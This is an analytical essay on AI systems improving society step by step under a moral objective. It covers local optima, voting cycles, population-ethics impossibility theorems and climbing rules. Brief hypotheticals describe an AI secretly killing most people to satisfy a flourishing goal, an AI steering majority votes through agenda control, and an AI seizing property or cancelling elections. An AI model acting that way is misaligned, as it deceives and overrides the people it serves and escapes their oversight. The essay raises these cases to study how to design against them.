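# Local and global optima when an AI improves the world step by step under a moral objective

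## What does it mean for an AI to hill-climb a moral objective?

Hill-climbing is a simple search method. It starts from some arrangement, looks at those one small change away, moves to a better one, and repeats this until no small change helps. Planners use related methods for problems such as delivery routes, where a single route is easy to evaluate but there are too many possible routes to check them all.

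An AI system could use the same method on a society. People would give the system a function that scores how good each possible state of society is, and the system would propose or carry out a series of reforms, each of which raises the score. This is appealing because no reform makes society worse, as the function measures it. But the process can end at a state that no single reform improves, even though a much better state exists, because reaching it would mean passing through worse ones. How bad that is depends on what the scores represent and how the possible societies are arranged relative to one another.

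### The terms

A *moral objective* is a function that gives each possible state of society a number, with higher numbers for morally better states (some philosophers doubt that one number can represent how good a state is). A *state* is a complete combination of laws, institutions and practices. Its *neighbourhood* is the set of states society can reach from it in one step. *Hill-climbing* means moving repeatedly to a higher-scoring neighbour and stopping when there is none. The stopping point is a *local optimum*, a state that scores at least as high as every neighbour. A *global optimum* scores at least as high as every other possible state. A local optimum that scores lower than a global optimum is a *lesser peak*.

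In symbols, let X be the set of all states, V(x) the score of state x, and N(x) the neighbourhood of x. Then:

- x is a local optimum if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every y in N(x);
- x is a global optimum if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every y in X.

Every global optimum is therefore a local optimum, but a local optimum is often not global. A hill-climber at x moves to some neighbour y with V(y) > V(x). Because the score rises at every step, the climber can never return to a state it has left. If there are finitely many states, it must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a local optimum, which is not guaranteed to be global.

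A state may have several better neighbours, so the climber needs a rule for choosing among them. A common rule, steepest ascent, is to move to the neighbour with the highest score. The *basin* of a peak under a given rule is the set of starting states from which the climber ends at that peak.

### A society with three institutions

Suppose a society can have or lack each of three institutions, and can introduce or abolish one per step. Each of the eight possible states has a three-digit label, with 1 for an institution that exists and 0 for one that does not, so 100 is the society with only the first institution.

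| State | Score | Neighbours (with their scores) | Steepest upward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 50 | 100 (60), 010 (55), 001 (52) | to 100 |
| 100 | 60 | 000 (50), 110 (58), 101 (57) | none |
| 010 | 55 | 000 (50), 110 (58), 011 (70) | to 011 |
| 001 | 52 | 000 (50), 101 (57), 011 (70) | to 011 |
| 110 | 58 | 100 (60), 010 (55), 111 (100) | to 111 |
| 101 | 57 | 100 (60), 001 (52), 111 (100) | to 111 |
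| 011 | 70 | 010 (55), 001 (52), 111 (100) | to 111 |
| 111 | 100 | 110 (58), 101 (57), 011 (70) | none |

(State 100 scores 60. The score of 100 belongs to state 111.)

An AI that starts at 000 and follows steepest ascent introduces the first institution, because doing so raises the score by 10, more than the 5 or 2 it would gain from the others. It then stops at 100, a local optimum, because the three neighbouring states score 50, 58 and 57, all below 100's score of 60. The global optimum is 111, which has the highest score of the eight states, 40 points above 100. The other six states each have at least one better neighbour, so none of them is a local optimum.

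Under steepest ascent, the basin of 100 contains only 000 and 100 itself, and the other six states belong to the basin of 111. A different rule would give different basins. For example, a climber that took the first improvement it found might move from 110 to 100, a gain of 2, and stop there, even though another neighbor of 110 offered a gain of 42.

Whether 100 is a peak depends on how much one step can change. If the society could change two institutions at once, 111 would be a neighbour of 100 and the AI would move there directly. So saying that a society is stuck at a local optimum is partly a claim about which changes are feasible, and two people who agree on every score in the table could still disagree about whether the society is stuck.

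With eight states there is a best one, since any finite list of numbers has a largest. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) make a similar but more ambitious claim about moral conduct in *From computational ethics to morality*. They model it as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in each situation. By a standard theorem, an optimal policy always exists if the situations and actions are finite in number and the rewards are bounded. This policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that earns the most reward over time, and they call it an objective ethic.

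That name seems too grand. The theorem takes the reward function as given, but most moral argument is about what the reward function should be. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho themselves suggest that moral disagreement between people or cultures may come down to different reward functions. Proving that a best policy exists also does little to help find it. The two also cite a proof that an agent can learn the best policy by trial and error, but one of its conditions is that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation forever, which no society can do with its institutions.

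The practical reason to hill-climb is that there are too many possible societies to score in advance. Thirty yes/no institutions give more than a billion states, but each state has only thirty neighbours to score. An AI that could score every state would not need to climb, because it could pick the best one and then work out how to reach it.

### Where the picture comes from

The image of a climb over uneven ground comes from biology. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced what is now called a fitness landscape. Each possible genotype is a location, similar genotypes lie close together, and a location's height is the reproductive success of organisms with that genotype. A population moves uphill by small genetic changes until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one. Wright pictured the genotypes as the corners of a many-dimensional cube. The eight states above fit on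 an ordinary cube, with a state at each corner and a reform along each edge.

The analogy describes the geometry well but is weaker elsewhere. Someone has to choose a moral objective, whereas fitness is a matter of whether organisms leave offspring. Natural selection also has no foresight, while an AI may be able to estimate the score of a society that does not yet exist. If the AI still stops at 100, the cause is the rule it follows or the limits of its estimates, and its designers could try to change either.

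Sam Harris, an American writer who trained in neuroscience, applied this picture to ethics in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He describes "a space of real and potential outcomes" in which the peaks are the greatest well-being that conscious creatures could have and the valleys are the deepest suffering. Cultural practices, ethical codes and forms of government move people across this space. Harris does not expect only one peak, and he argues that having several would not make them any less real. He compares this to diet, where many foods are healthy but there is still a clear difference between food and poison.

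Harris (2024) restates his view in *Facts & Values* and says there are probably many peaks. For example, people in one flourishing society might train themselves to care no more for their own children than for anyone else's, while people in another might still favor their own, within limits, and correct for this through fair institutions.

Carrier, a sympathetic reader of Harris, argues that there can be several peaks because the parts of a value system interact, so a part that works well in one system can cause trouble in another. The institutions in the eight-state society interact in this way. Adding the second institution raises the score by 5 if neither of the others exists, lowers it by 2 if only the first exists, raises it by 18 if only the third exists, and raises it by 43 if both exist. If each institution had added a fixed positive amount regardless of the others, 111 would have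 been the only peak and every climb would have reached it.

Harris mostly has in mind peaks that are about equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one a society reaches. The difficulty for a hill-climbing AI comes from unequal peaks, which his picture allows but he discusses less. He calls ethics a "navigation problem" and insists that people can be wrong about how to reach somewhere higher, but he does not ask in that discussion whether getting there might first require making things worse.

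The book comes closer when Harris imagines a universe in which a wretched life on earth really earns endless happiness afterwards. He thinks the supposition unreasonable, but accepts that if it were true, we would be obliged to arrange such lives for as many people as possible. His answer implies that a worse period can be worth going through for what follows. He also compares moral principles to the chess player's rule against losing the queen, which a strong player sometimes breaks. He uses the comparison to show that moral principles can have exceptions, but a queen sacrifice also illustrates accepting a worse state in order to reach a better one.

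Critics have mostly attacked another part of the book, its claim that science can determine human values. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that if two ways of living well correspond to two different brain states, saying which is better requires a moral judgement that a brain scan can't provide. This objection leaves the geometry intact but casts doubt on whether science alone can determine the heights.

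### Proposals for the function itself

An AI can hill-climb a moral objective only after someone has written that objective down as a function, and a few researchers have tried to say what the function should look like. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) starts from classical utilitarianism, which judges an action by the happiness it produces, but replaces happiness with a scientific measure of whatever final goal a society chooses. Their example is well-being, for which psychologists have measures such as PERMA (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement). Aliman and Kester call the result an ethical goal function, which society writes with help from science and technology and then revises.

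They describe the framework as non-normative because it specifies what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility, not what anyone ought to do. This is less neutral than it sounds, because the society still has to make a moral choice about its goal.

The more important departure is that Aliman and Kester argue utility should depend on the whole transition, from starting state through action to outcome. They want to prevent *perverse instantiation*, where an AI satisfies its goal literally but in a way that horrifies the people who set it. An AI told to make all people flourish might secretly kill most of humanity until the few who remain, knowing nothing of it, all flourish. A good measure of well-being does not rule this out, because the final state may score very well even though the way the AI reached it was wrong.

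Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, put this into symbols. Their function Uₓ(s, a, s′) takes in a starting state s, an action a and a resulting state s′, as a particular person x perceives them, and gives out a number for how ethically desirable x finds the transition. That number depends on x's mental state, which in turn depends on bodily feeling, on what x perceives of the surroundings and on past experience. For a whole society they propose an approximation:

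U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Here n runs over the members of society, and each Cᵢ is a cluster of measurable factors, which may be emotional, cultural or legal. The function fₙᵢ describes how person n's approval varies with those factors, and wₙᵢ is the weight n gives them. Each person's weights add up to one, so the procedure resembles a vote in which everyone has the same total to distribute. People can have different preferences as long as they agree on which factors are admissible, how to add up the results, and how to check afterwards whether the function did any good.

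Aliman and Kester proposed all of this without experiments, and they concede that asking people to rate every possible transition would not scale. They also expect society to update the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections. Each update changes the landscape, so a state that was a peak may lie on a slope afterward.

Aliman and Kester's argument directly challenges V(x), which scores a state and ignores how it came about. They compare a population of about 10 billion people with excellent lives to one of about 10,000 billion whose lives are barely acceptable. A function that multiplies the number of people by their welfare may rank the huge population higher, which most people today find repugnant. But people who already lived in the huge population might find the opposite move repugnant, since reaching the smaller one could involve mass death. Each society would then prefer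 to stay as it is. Both would behave like local optima, even though no single scoring of states produces both judgements.

Counting a society's history as part of its state partly fixes this. A world of 10 billion people after a genocide and the same world without one are then different states with different scores. V(x) keeps its form, but there are many more states to score. The eight-state example leaves history out, which is acceptable for an illustration, but it would be reckless to do so in a real objective.

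In *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, Waldner (2025) imagines a many-dimensional "moral space" M in which an AI could represent every morally relevant distinction. An ethical evaluation function ε : S × I × A → M maps the scenario the system faces, its social conditioning (norms, memories and learned habits of judgement) and a possible action to a point in M. A second function, f : M → ℝ, turns that point into a single number, and the action is admissible if the number exceeds a threshold τ.

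As it stands, this is a filter on actions. Any two actions that clear the threshold are equally admissible, even if their scores differ widely, so the system is not told to seek higher scores. A designer could make it hill-climb by telling it to maximize f, but f scores actions in context, whereas V scores whole societies. Nobody has built M. Waldner presents it as a research agenda and requires that people be able to keep revising it, so that early moral mistakes do not become permanent.

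Training a neural network is also a stepwise search. Gradient descent adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error, and Waldner sketches a "moral loss" that would shape a language model this way. Hill-climbing through states of society is a separate search, in which each step changes a law, an institution or a practice. An AI whose training had gone perfectly could still lead a society from 000 to 100 and leave it there.

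## When does a local optimum deserve to be called a moral peak?

An AI that stops at 100 has found a local optimum of its function, but 100 may not be a good place for a society to stop. A *moral peak* is a local optimum whose height also reflects what people have reason to want. A stopping point can fall short of this in three ways. There may be no consistent ranking of states, which leaves height undefined. The AI's list of possible moves may omit moves to better states nearby. Or the function may rank the state and its neighbours wrongly.

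### Majorities that go in circles

Giving every state a number restricts what "better than" can mean. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the ranking must be *complete*, meaning that any two states can be compared. Numerical order also has no cycles, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then C cannot be better than A.

One obvious way to get a ranking is to let people vote. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a bus line, and three voters rank them like this:

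| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | clinic | school | bus line |
| Voter 2 | school | bus line | clinic |
| Voter 3 | bus line | clinic | school |

Three voters rank a clinic, a school and a bus line. The clinic beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the bus line by two to one, and the bus line beats the clinic by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. An AI that made every change a majority wanted would replace the clinic with the bus line, the bus line with the school and the school with the clinic, and then start again. A points system (two for a first choice, one for a second) would end the cycle, but it gives each option three points, so the AI would rate them all equally even though two of the three voters would always prefer to switch to another option.

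Majority votes can go round in very large circles. The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated each policy as a point in a space of two or more dimensions, where every voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. He showed that some sequence of majority votes leads from any point to any other, unless one policy can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a similar result for much more general preferences.

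For example, three voters have their favourite points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), where the two numbers might be spending on health and housing relative to some baseline. The table gives each voter's distance from five policies, in the order they are considered.

| Policy | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | (start) |
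| (7, 7) | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2 and 3 |
| (6, −6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 1 and 2 |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1 and 3 |
| (14, 14) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 2 and 3 |

Every change wins by two votes to one. Yet all three voters are further from (14, 14) than from (2, 2), so after four majority decisions everybody likes the policy less than the original. Each proposal is close to the mirror image of the current policy, reflected in the line through two voters' favourite points, so those two gain a little and the third loses a lot. An AI that chose which reforms to put to a vote could do this with a majority at every step, so majority approval of each step is a poor defence of the final policy.

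Extreme outcomes are less of a worry than the theorem alone suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that to reach them, whoever sets the agenda must know all the voters' preferences, and voters must back any proposal they prefer, however slightly, without thinking ahead to later votes. The paper also calculates how far each vote can move a policy away from the centre of opinion, using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. If the yolk has radius r, one vote can move the policy at most 2r further out.

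Small steps make this limit much tighter. With r = 1 and no step longer than 6, a policy 10 units from the centre can move outward by at most about 0.6 in one vote, and a policy 30 units out by only 0.2. The last jump in the table covers about 27 units, so a reformer limited to steps of 6 could not make it.

But limiting the climb to small steps doesn't create a peak where there was none. Feld and colleagues note that if some distant policy beats the current one, so does every policy on the straight line between them. A majority therefore always prefers some nearby policy to the current one, and a climb by majority vote can wander around the centre forever. Institutions that decide by yes/no votes can cause a similar problem. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority votes over interconnected propositions, finds that the result can depend on the order of voting whenever separate votes on each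 proposition give an inconsistent set.

### Moral judgements that go in circles

A designer could respond by ignoring votes and scoring people's welfare directly. This avoids Condorcet's problem, which is about what majorities prefer, not what is morally better. But the moral judgements of a single thoughtful person can form a circle too. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example, the Mere Addition argument, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

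Suppose a world has 10 billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. The first step adds 10 billion people at level 30, whose lives are still worth living and whose existence harms nobody. It is hard to say that this makes the world worse. The second step shares out resources so that all 20 billion live at 70. This looks like an improvement, because it makes everyone equal and raises both total welfare and the average, which was 65, although the original people are worse off than before. After ten rounds of these two steps in the same proportions, there are 10,240 billion people at level 2.8, with lives barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that such a world is better than the first. Anyone who accepts every step but thinks the last world is worse than the first ranks the worlds in a circle.

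The paradox does not arise for a climber that adds up welfare, since its score rises by 40 per cent in every round. Each function has to break the chain somewhere, and a climber that averages welfare does so by rejecting the first addition.

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws a strong conclusion: AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which replace Parfit's intuitions with exact conditions. The simplest theorem has four:

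- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: making existing people better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: for any well-off group there is some larger, badly-off group such that an equal population of the same combined size, living at any chosen level in between, is at least as good as the two groups together.
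- Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it has higher welfare than everyone in the other.

No ranking can satisfy all four conditions together, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the excellent population from the Quality condition is at level 100. Raising it to 101 and adding an enormous number of people at level 1 gives a population that is no worse, by Dominance Addition. The same number of people, all at level 2, is at least as good as this mixture, by Inequality Aversion. Raising everyone to level 3 is better still, by Egalitarian Dominance. But level 3 is still very low, so by Quality the original excellent population is at least as good as this last one. The excellent population would therefore have to be better than itself.

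Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not help, because people's answers to pairwise questions contain the same circle, and a network that outputs one number must still break it. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare does not help either, because a rate that seems sensible today could let the total far outweigh the average once technology allows a much larger population.

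Another way out is to give up one of the conditions, as some philosophers do when they accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system now, when there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus. That is a serious objection, but it concerns who may make the choice and how confidently. The theorem shows that every complete, cycle-free utility function contradicts at least one of four very attractive judgements, but it doesn't rule out such functions. Total welfare is one, and it violates Quality. The theorem applies most directly to reforms that change how many people exist. Eckersley suspects that similar results hold for conflicts between welfare, freedom, knowledge and fairness. Researchers have proved some for fairness, but the rest is conjecture.

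He himself prefers to let the ranking be uncertain. In one version the AI may treat two states as *incomparable*, neither better nor worse nor equal. At least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. A state may have no better neighbour merely because the AI cannot compare it with its neighbours, and calling that state a peak would be a mistake. Treating incomparable states as equal is also risky. Suppose A-plus is slightly better than A, and B is incomparable with both. An AI that moves freely between states it treats as equal could go from A-plus to B and then to A, ending in a worse state without taking any step it ranked as a loss.

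In the other version the AI assigns a probability to each comparison. Any consistent ranking makes at least one of the four judgements in the circle false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/4 or more. This represents doubt honestly but does not guarantee a landscape. If an AI gives each of the three voters' rankings of the clinic, school and bus line a 1/3 probability of being the morally correct one, each majority judgement is true with probability 2/3, and an AI that takes every step that is probably an improvement goes round Condorcet's circle. Eckersley suggests a more cautious rule, under which the AI acts only if one option is more likely to be best than the next by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Here each option has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the AI would stop and ask.

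In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) reject any single number as the sole guide. They argue that people differ too much in their values and ideas of fairness, and that a society does better to set boundaries and react quickly when something goes wrong. Yet they also write that societies get stuck at local optima, on small hills with larger mountains beyond, and that claim requires at least a partial ranking of societies. A defensible position is that some societies are clearly better than others, even though some pairs can't be ranked.

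### Which moves count

Even if the ranking is sound, a state can look like a peak simply because the list of moves is short. State 100, for example, is a local optimum only while institutions have to change one at a time. Adding moves can remove local optima but never create them, since a state that scores at least as high as all its neighbours still does when some of those neighbours are taken away. If every state is a neighbour, only global optima remain.

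Which steps belong on the list is partly a question of fact, such as how much a legislature can pass or an administration can carry out at once, and partly a moral question. An AI might reach higher-scoring states in one step by seizing property or cancelling an election. Forbidding such steps seems right to me as a matter of design, but it may create peaks that would not otherwise exist. A peak is then a state from which nothing better can be reached by permissible means, so people who disagree about which means are permissible will also disagree about which states are peaks.

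The list of options also depends on which things the AI can tell apart. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives an example about moderating a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" who links the two camps. The platform can sanction the extremists alone, or the extremists and the connector. Sanctioning only the extremists is better in the long run, with a value of −0.634 against −0.955 (closer to zero means less polarisation and disagreement). But a planner whose model lumps the connector together with the extremists has to treat all three alike, so the better option is not on its list, however far ahead it looks.

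### Whether the nearby heights are right

The score can also be wrong. For 100 to be a moral peak, people must have at least as much reason to want 100 as to want each of its neighbours. That depends on only three of the 28 possible comparisons between the eight states, those of 100 with 000, 110 and 101. The score of 111 could be badly wrong, and 100 would still be a moral peak as long as those three comparisons were right.

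This is a much weaker demand than that the whole function be right, and a more realistic one, because people know more about societies close to their own than about distant ones. It is also a separate demand. A function might correctly put 111 at the top and still misjudge the ground around 100, which scores only 2 points more than 110 and 3 more than 101. If the function undervalues 110 by just 3 points, 100 is no moral peak, and the AI has stopped one step short of an improvement. The margin at 111 is 30 points, so a small error there changes nothing. (Whether it is wise to head for the top of a function that is wrong further away is a separate problem.)

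Whether a state is a peak depends only on how it ranks against its neighbours. Climbing to it also requires every comparison along the route to be right, and steepest ascent relies on the sizes of the differences as well.

The heights on a moral landscape can be wrong even when the underlying values are right. In the moderation example, Kanwal and colleagues assume that the planner knows the correct welfare function and exactly how the network behaves. When it looks two steps ahead, it prefers to sanction the connector too, which scores −0.088, compared with −0.297 for sparing it. When it looks ten steps ahead, it prefers to spare the connector, which scores −0.581, compared with −0.715 for sanctioning it. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, and the connector's resentment slowly spreads to everyone. Whether sanctioning the connector counts as a step up therefore depends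 on how far ahead the planner looks. The example is a toy with hand-picked parameters, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

### Are we already at a peak?

People often object to a reform without wanting its opposite, in effect claiming that society is already at a local optimum. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) offer a way to challenge this claim, using the example of a safe and affordable method of raising human intelligence. Many people expect the overall consequences of such a method to be bad, and most of them would presumably also expect bad consequences from lowering intelligence. Those who expect both must believe that the present level happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it.

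The Reversal Test places the burden of proof on people who think that changing some parameter in either direction would be bad overall. They owe an explanation of why no change to it could improve matters. If they have none, there is reason to suspect *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. The argument is that few of the many values a continuous parameter can take are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the actual value were one.

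Some of the evidence that people misjudge in this way comes from a survey of Californian electricity customers that Bostrom and Ord describe. Some customers had reliable service, and others had cheaper service with more power cuts. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, both groups answered as if they were already at a peak. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's service. In the second, 58.3 per cent kept their less reliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

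The burden can be met, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four arguments that might meet it. Evolution may have already optimized a biological trait, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. The drawbacks of making the change may be too great. The risks may outweigh the likely gains. Or one may hold that morality concerns benefits to people who will exist anyway, which leaves no general reason to create different people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these succeeds as an argument against enhancing intelligence.

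The cost of change matters most for a hill-climber. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is superior, but switching to it might cost the United States more than it gained. Kloumann and Tygert use the same example to illustrate a country caught by local optimisation. Both descriptions can be true, because the country is on a slope if V scores only the finished states but may be on a peak if V also counts the cost of switching.

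Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test to deal with transition costs and similar objections. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent therapy would raise intelligence just enough to offset it. Using the therapy seems clearly right. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people were before it arrived. If it seems absurd to add fresh poison to prevent this, then the higher level of intelligence is better, and there is a strong initial case for the therapy even if no poison had ever appeared.

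These tests have limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord state themselves. The simple test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Some parameters really are at a local optimum. For example, if a person has exactly the average level of welfare, making them better or worse off increases inequality. The tests also cover only consequences, so they cannot fully address objections to the means. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

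The rarity argument is also weaker for the societies considered here, because their institutions are yes/no choices. A society without a constitutional court can introduce one, but it cannot move in the opposite direction because it already has none. Local optima are also not always rare, since two of the states in the eight-state society are local optima.

A society that an AI has been improving for years has stopped at a local optimum of V because the AI found nothing higher. Bostrom and Ord reply to the argument from evolution that natural selection tunes traits for reproduction in a past environment, which is different from making present lives go well. A similar reply applies here. The AI's search explains why the society is at a peak of V, but leaves open whether V measures what people have reason to want.

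### One mountain, or several ways of climbing

The heights are hard to check partly because moral theories disagree about them. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that this disagreement is shallower than it looks, because the best versions of three traditions support the same principles: Kantian ethics (principles everyone could will as universal laws), contractualism (principles nobody could reasonably reject) and consequentialism (principles that would make things go best). Their defenders, he wrote, are climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he is right, agreement between the theories about a state and its neighbours would be good evidence that the heights there are right, and the remaining disagreements should shrink as each theory improves.

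Kanwal and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They assume one fixed moral objective, without saying what it is, and treat ethical theories as "locally efficient strategies" for pursuing it with limited time, information and computing power. An agent must choose how many people and relationships to represent (*breadth*) and how far ahead to follow the consequences (*depth*). With a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. A utilitarian agent uses its budget for breadth, while a contractualist agent considers few people in great depth. Deontology, the ethics of rules and duties, saves effort by ruling out many actions in advance, and virtue ethics relies on trained dispositions, without forecasting at the moment of choice. "Local" here refers to the kinds of problem a strategy suits, so a locally efficient theory is not a local optimum among states of society.

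On this view, two people who want exactly the same thing may disagree permanently because they approximate it differently. Kanwal and colleagues measure the quality of a strategy by its *regret*, the value lost compared with an agent that has no such limits. In the moderation example, the two-step planner's regret is about 0.32.

The account fits some moral disagreement well, particularly the kind that comes from attending to different people or different periods of time, but it fits contractualism badly. In Kanwal and colleagues' formalism, utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, while contractualism counts only the welfare of whoever fares worst. These two functions sometimes recommend different actions, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. A committed deontologist would also deny that the rule against killing an innocent person is a shortcut that a better-informed agent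 could drop. Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the theories caricatures, and they accept that some disagreement is about values themselves.

The two accounts suggest different checks for an AI that has stopped climbing. If Parfit is right, its designers could check whether any neighbouring state is better under any of the main theories, and take a unanimous "no" as strong support for calling the current state a moral peak. If Kanwal and colleagues are right, unanimity counts for less, because applying every theory with the same short horizon or coarse model can lead to the same mistake each time. The designers would also need to repeat the comparison with a longer horizon and finer distinctions to see whether the state is still a peak.

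## Why do the starting point and the order of reforms decide where the climb ends?

In the eight-state society, an AI that starts at state 000 and follows steepest ascent introduces the first institution and gets stuck at state 100, which has a score of 60. If it had begun with the second institution, for a gain of 5 instead of 10, steepest ascent would then have added the third, raising the score from 55 to 70, and then the first, raising it from 70 to 100.

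So the largest immediate improvement can be the wrong first step, even when it is part of the best society. The first institution adds 30 points once the other two exist. But it works well alone and badly with only one of the others, so the AI never adds both.

The starting point matters for the same reason. Suppose an earlier government had already introduced the second institution. The AI would then start at 010 and climb to 111, ending 40 points higher than it would in an otherwise identical society that started without it. This is called *path dependence*, meaning that where the climb ends depends on where it began and on the order of the steps.

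### How the climbing rule redraws the basins

Seven upward routes lead out of 000. Three end at 100 and four end at 111, and the climbing rule determines which route the climb follows.

The AI can do less computation than steepest ascent requires by taking the first improvement it finds. It goes down a list of institutions, makes the first change that raises the score, and returns to the top. It does not have to score every neighbour, but the result depends on the order of the list. If the list runs 1, 2, 3, the AI goes from 000 to 100 and stops. If it runs 3, 2, 1, the AI goes from 000 through 001 and 011 to 111.

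The AI could also pick at random among the improving steps, or always take the smallest one. *Local Search Pivoting Rules and the Landscape Global Structure* (Tari and Ochoa, 2021) describes a more far-sighted rule, maximum expansion, which picks the improving neighbour with the most improving neighbours of its own and breaks ties by score. Starting from 000, an AI following this rule avoids 100 because it has no improving neighbours.

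| Climbing rule | End point from 000 | Size of 100's basin (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest step | 100 | 2 (000, 100) |
| First improvement found, list 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 4 (000, 100, 010, 110) |
| First improvement found, list 3, 2, 1 | 111 | 2 (100, 101) |
| Random improving step | 100 or 111, 50 per cent each | 3 (a sum of probabilities) |
| Smallest improving step | 100 | 6 (all except 011 and 111) |
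| Maximum expansion | 111 | 1 (100) |

Under the random rule, most states belong partly to both basins. Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini (2012), in *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes*, therefore measure a basin's size by adding up the probabilities of reaching its peak from each starting state. The basin of 100 has size 3, the sum of 1 from 100 itself, 1/2 each from 000, 110 and 101, and 1/4 each from 010 and 001.

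The scores are the same in every row, but the basin of the lesser peak ranges from one state to six. Choosing a rule from this table would be a mistake, because the smallest step, which does worst here, often does best on larger landscapes. Basseur and Goëffon (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Worst Improvement for Climbing NK-Landscapes*, compared twelve rules on 280 artificial NK landscapes, with each rule making 100 climbs per landscape from the same starting points. An *NK landscape* has N yes/no choices, and what each choice adds to the score depends on K of the others, with the amounts set at random.

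Steepest ascent reached the highest peaks on average when K was 1 or 2, and taking the smallest improving step did so when K was 4 or more. The margins were small. With 1,024 choices and K = 12, the average peak scored 0.7209 for the smallest step and 0.7064 for the steepest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Basseur and Goëffon suggest, as an intuition, that steepest ascent leads to the nearest peak, while a climb in small steps lasts longer and reaches higher ground before it runs out of improvements. In a society, a longer climb would also mean more reforms and more disruption, which these scores leave out.

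Even this advantage can disappear if climbing continues after the first peak. Tari and Ochoa moved each climber off its peak by changing five or ten choices at random, let it climb again, and repeated this until it had made 10,000 climbs. On NK landscapes, taking the smallest step then did consistently worse than taking the first improvement found. A society cannot rerun its history thousands of times, so Basseur and Goëffon's single climbs are the closer comparison. But a society has only one starting point, and their figures are averages over many.

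The order of reforms seems to matter most at low scores. On landscapes with 16 choices and K = 4, Ochoa and colleagues found 178 peaks on average, and a climb by random improving steps from a typical state could end at nearly 70 per cent of them. Almost every peak was reachable from low-scoring states, but at most one was reachable from high-scoring states. The eight-state society is similar, since all five states that score below 60 have an upward route to both peaks and none of the three that score 60 or more does. If real societies resemble these landscapes, designers who can study only a few reforms carefully should study the first few.

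*Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (Tomassini, Verel and Ochoa, 2008) found that higher peaks on NK landscapes tend to have wider basins, so on average a climb is more likely to end at the global optimum than at any other single peak. But the global optimum becomes harder to reach as the number of peaks grows, and even the most likely of 178 outcomes can be improbable.

### Do real societies behave like this?

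Kloumann and Tygert argue that people generally optimise locally, so where the climb ends depends on the starting point and the order of reforms. The technical term for this dependence on history is *hysteresis*. Their example of the United States' customary units fits well, because a country choosing its units for the first time would not face the cost of switching.

They list many reasons societies get stuck. Some are market failures, such as pollution, overfishing, sellers who know more than buyers, collusion, and barriers to new competitors. Others are human and institutional habits, including conformity, inertia and short-sighted decisions. They add that few people will accept a loss now for a large gain later, and that fewer still can bring about the broadly coordinated changes often needed to escape a poor local optimum.

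If a climber only ever goes up and the landscape has several peaks, the end point can depend on the start, as the eight states show. Kloumann and Tygert assert that actual societies are in this position, but they support this only with one-line examples and references to textbooks. They give no data on how often societies get stuck or how much better the alternatives would have been. One of their examples counts against the claim. They write that bloodletting took millennia to die out, but it did die out, which suggests a very slow climb rather than a peak.

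The list also includes obstacles that would not stop a moral hill-climber. A factory keeps polluting because the harm falls on other people. An AI whose function counted everyone's losses could score a cut in pollution as a step up, and would take that step if it had the power to. The need for many people to change at once is harder to overcome, because it limits which states are neighbours, and a better function would not change that.

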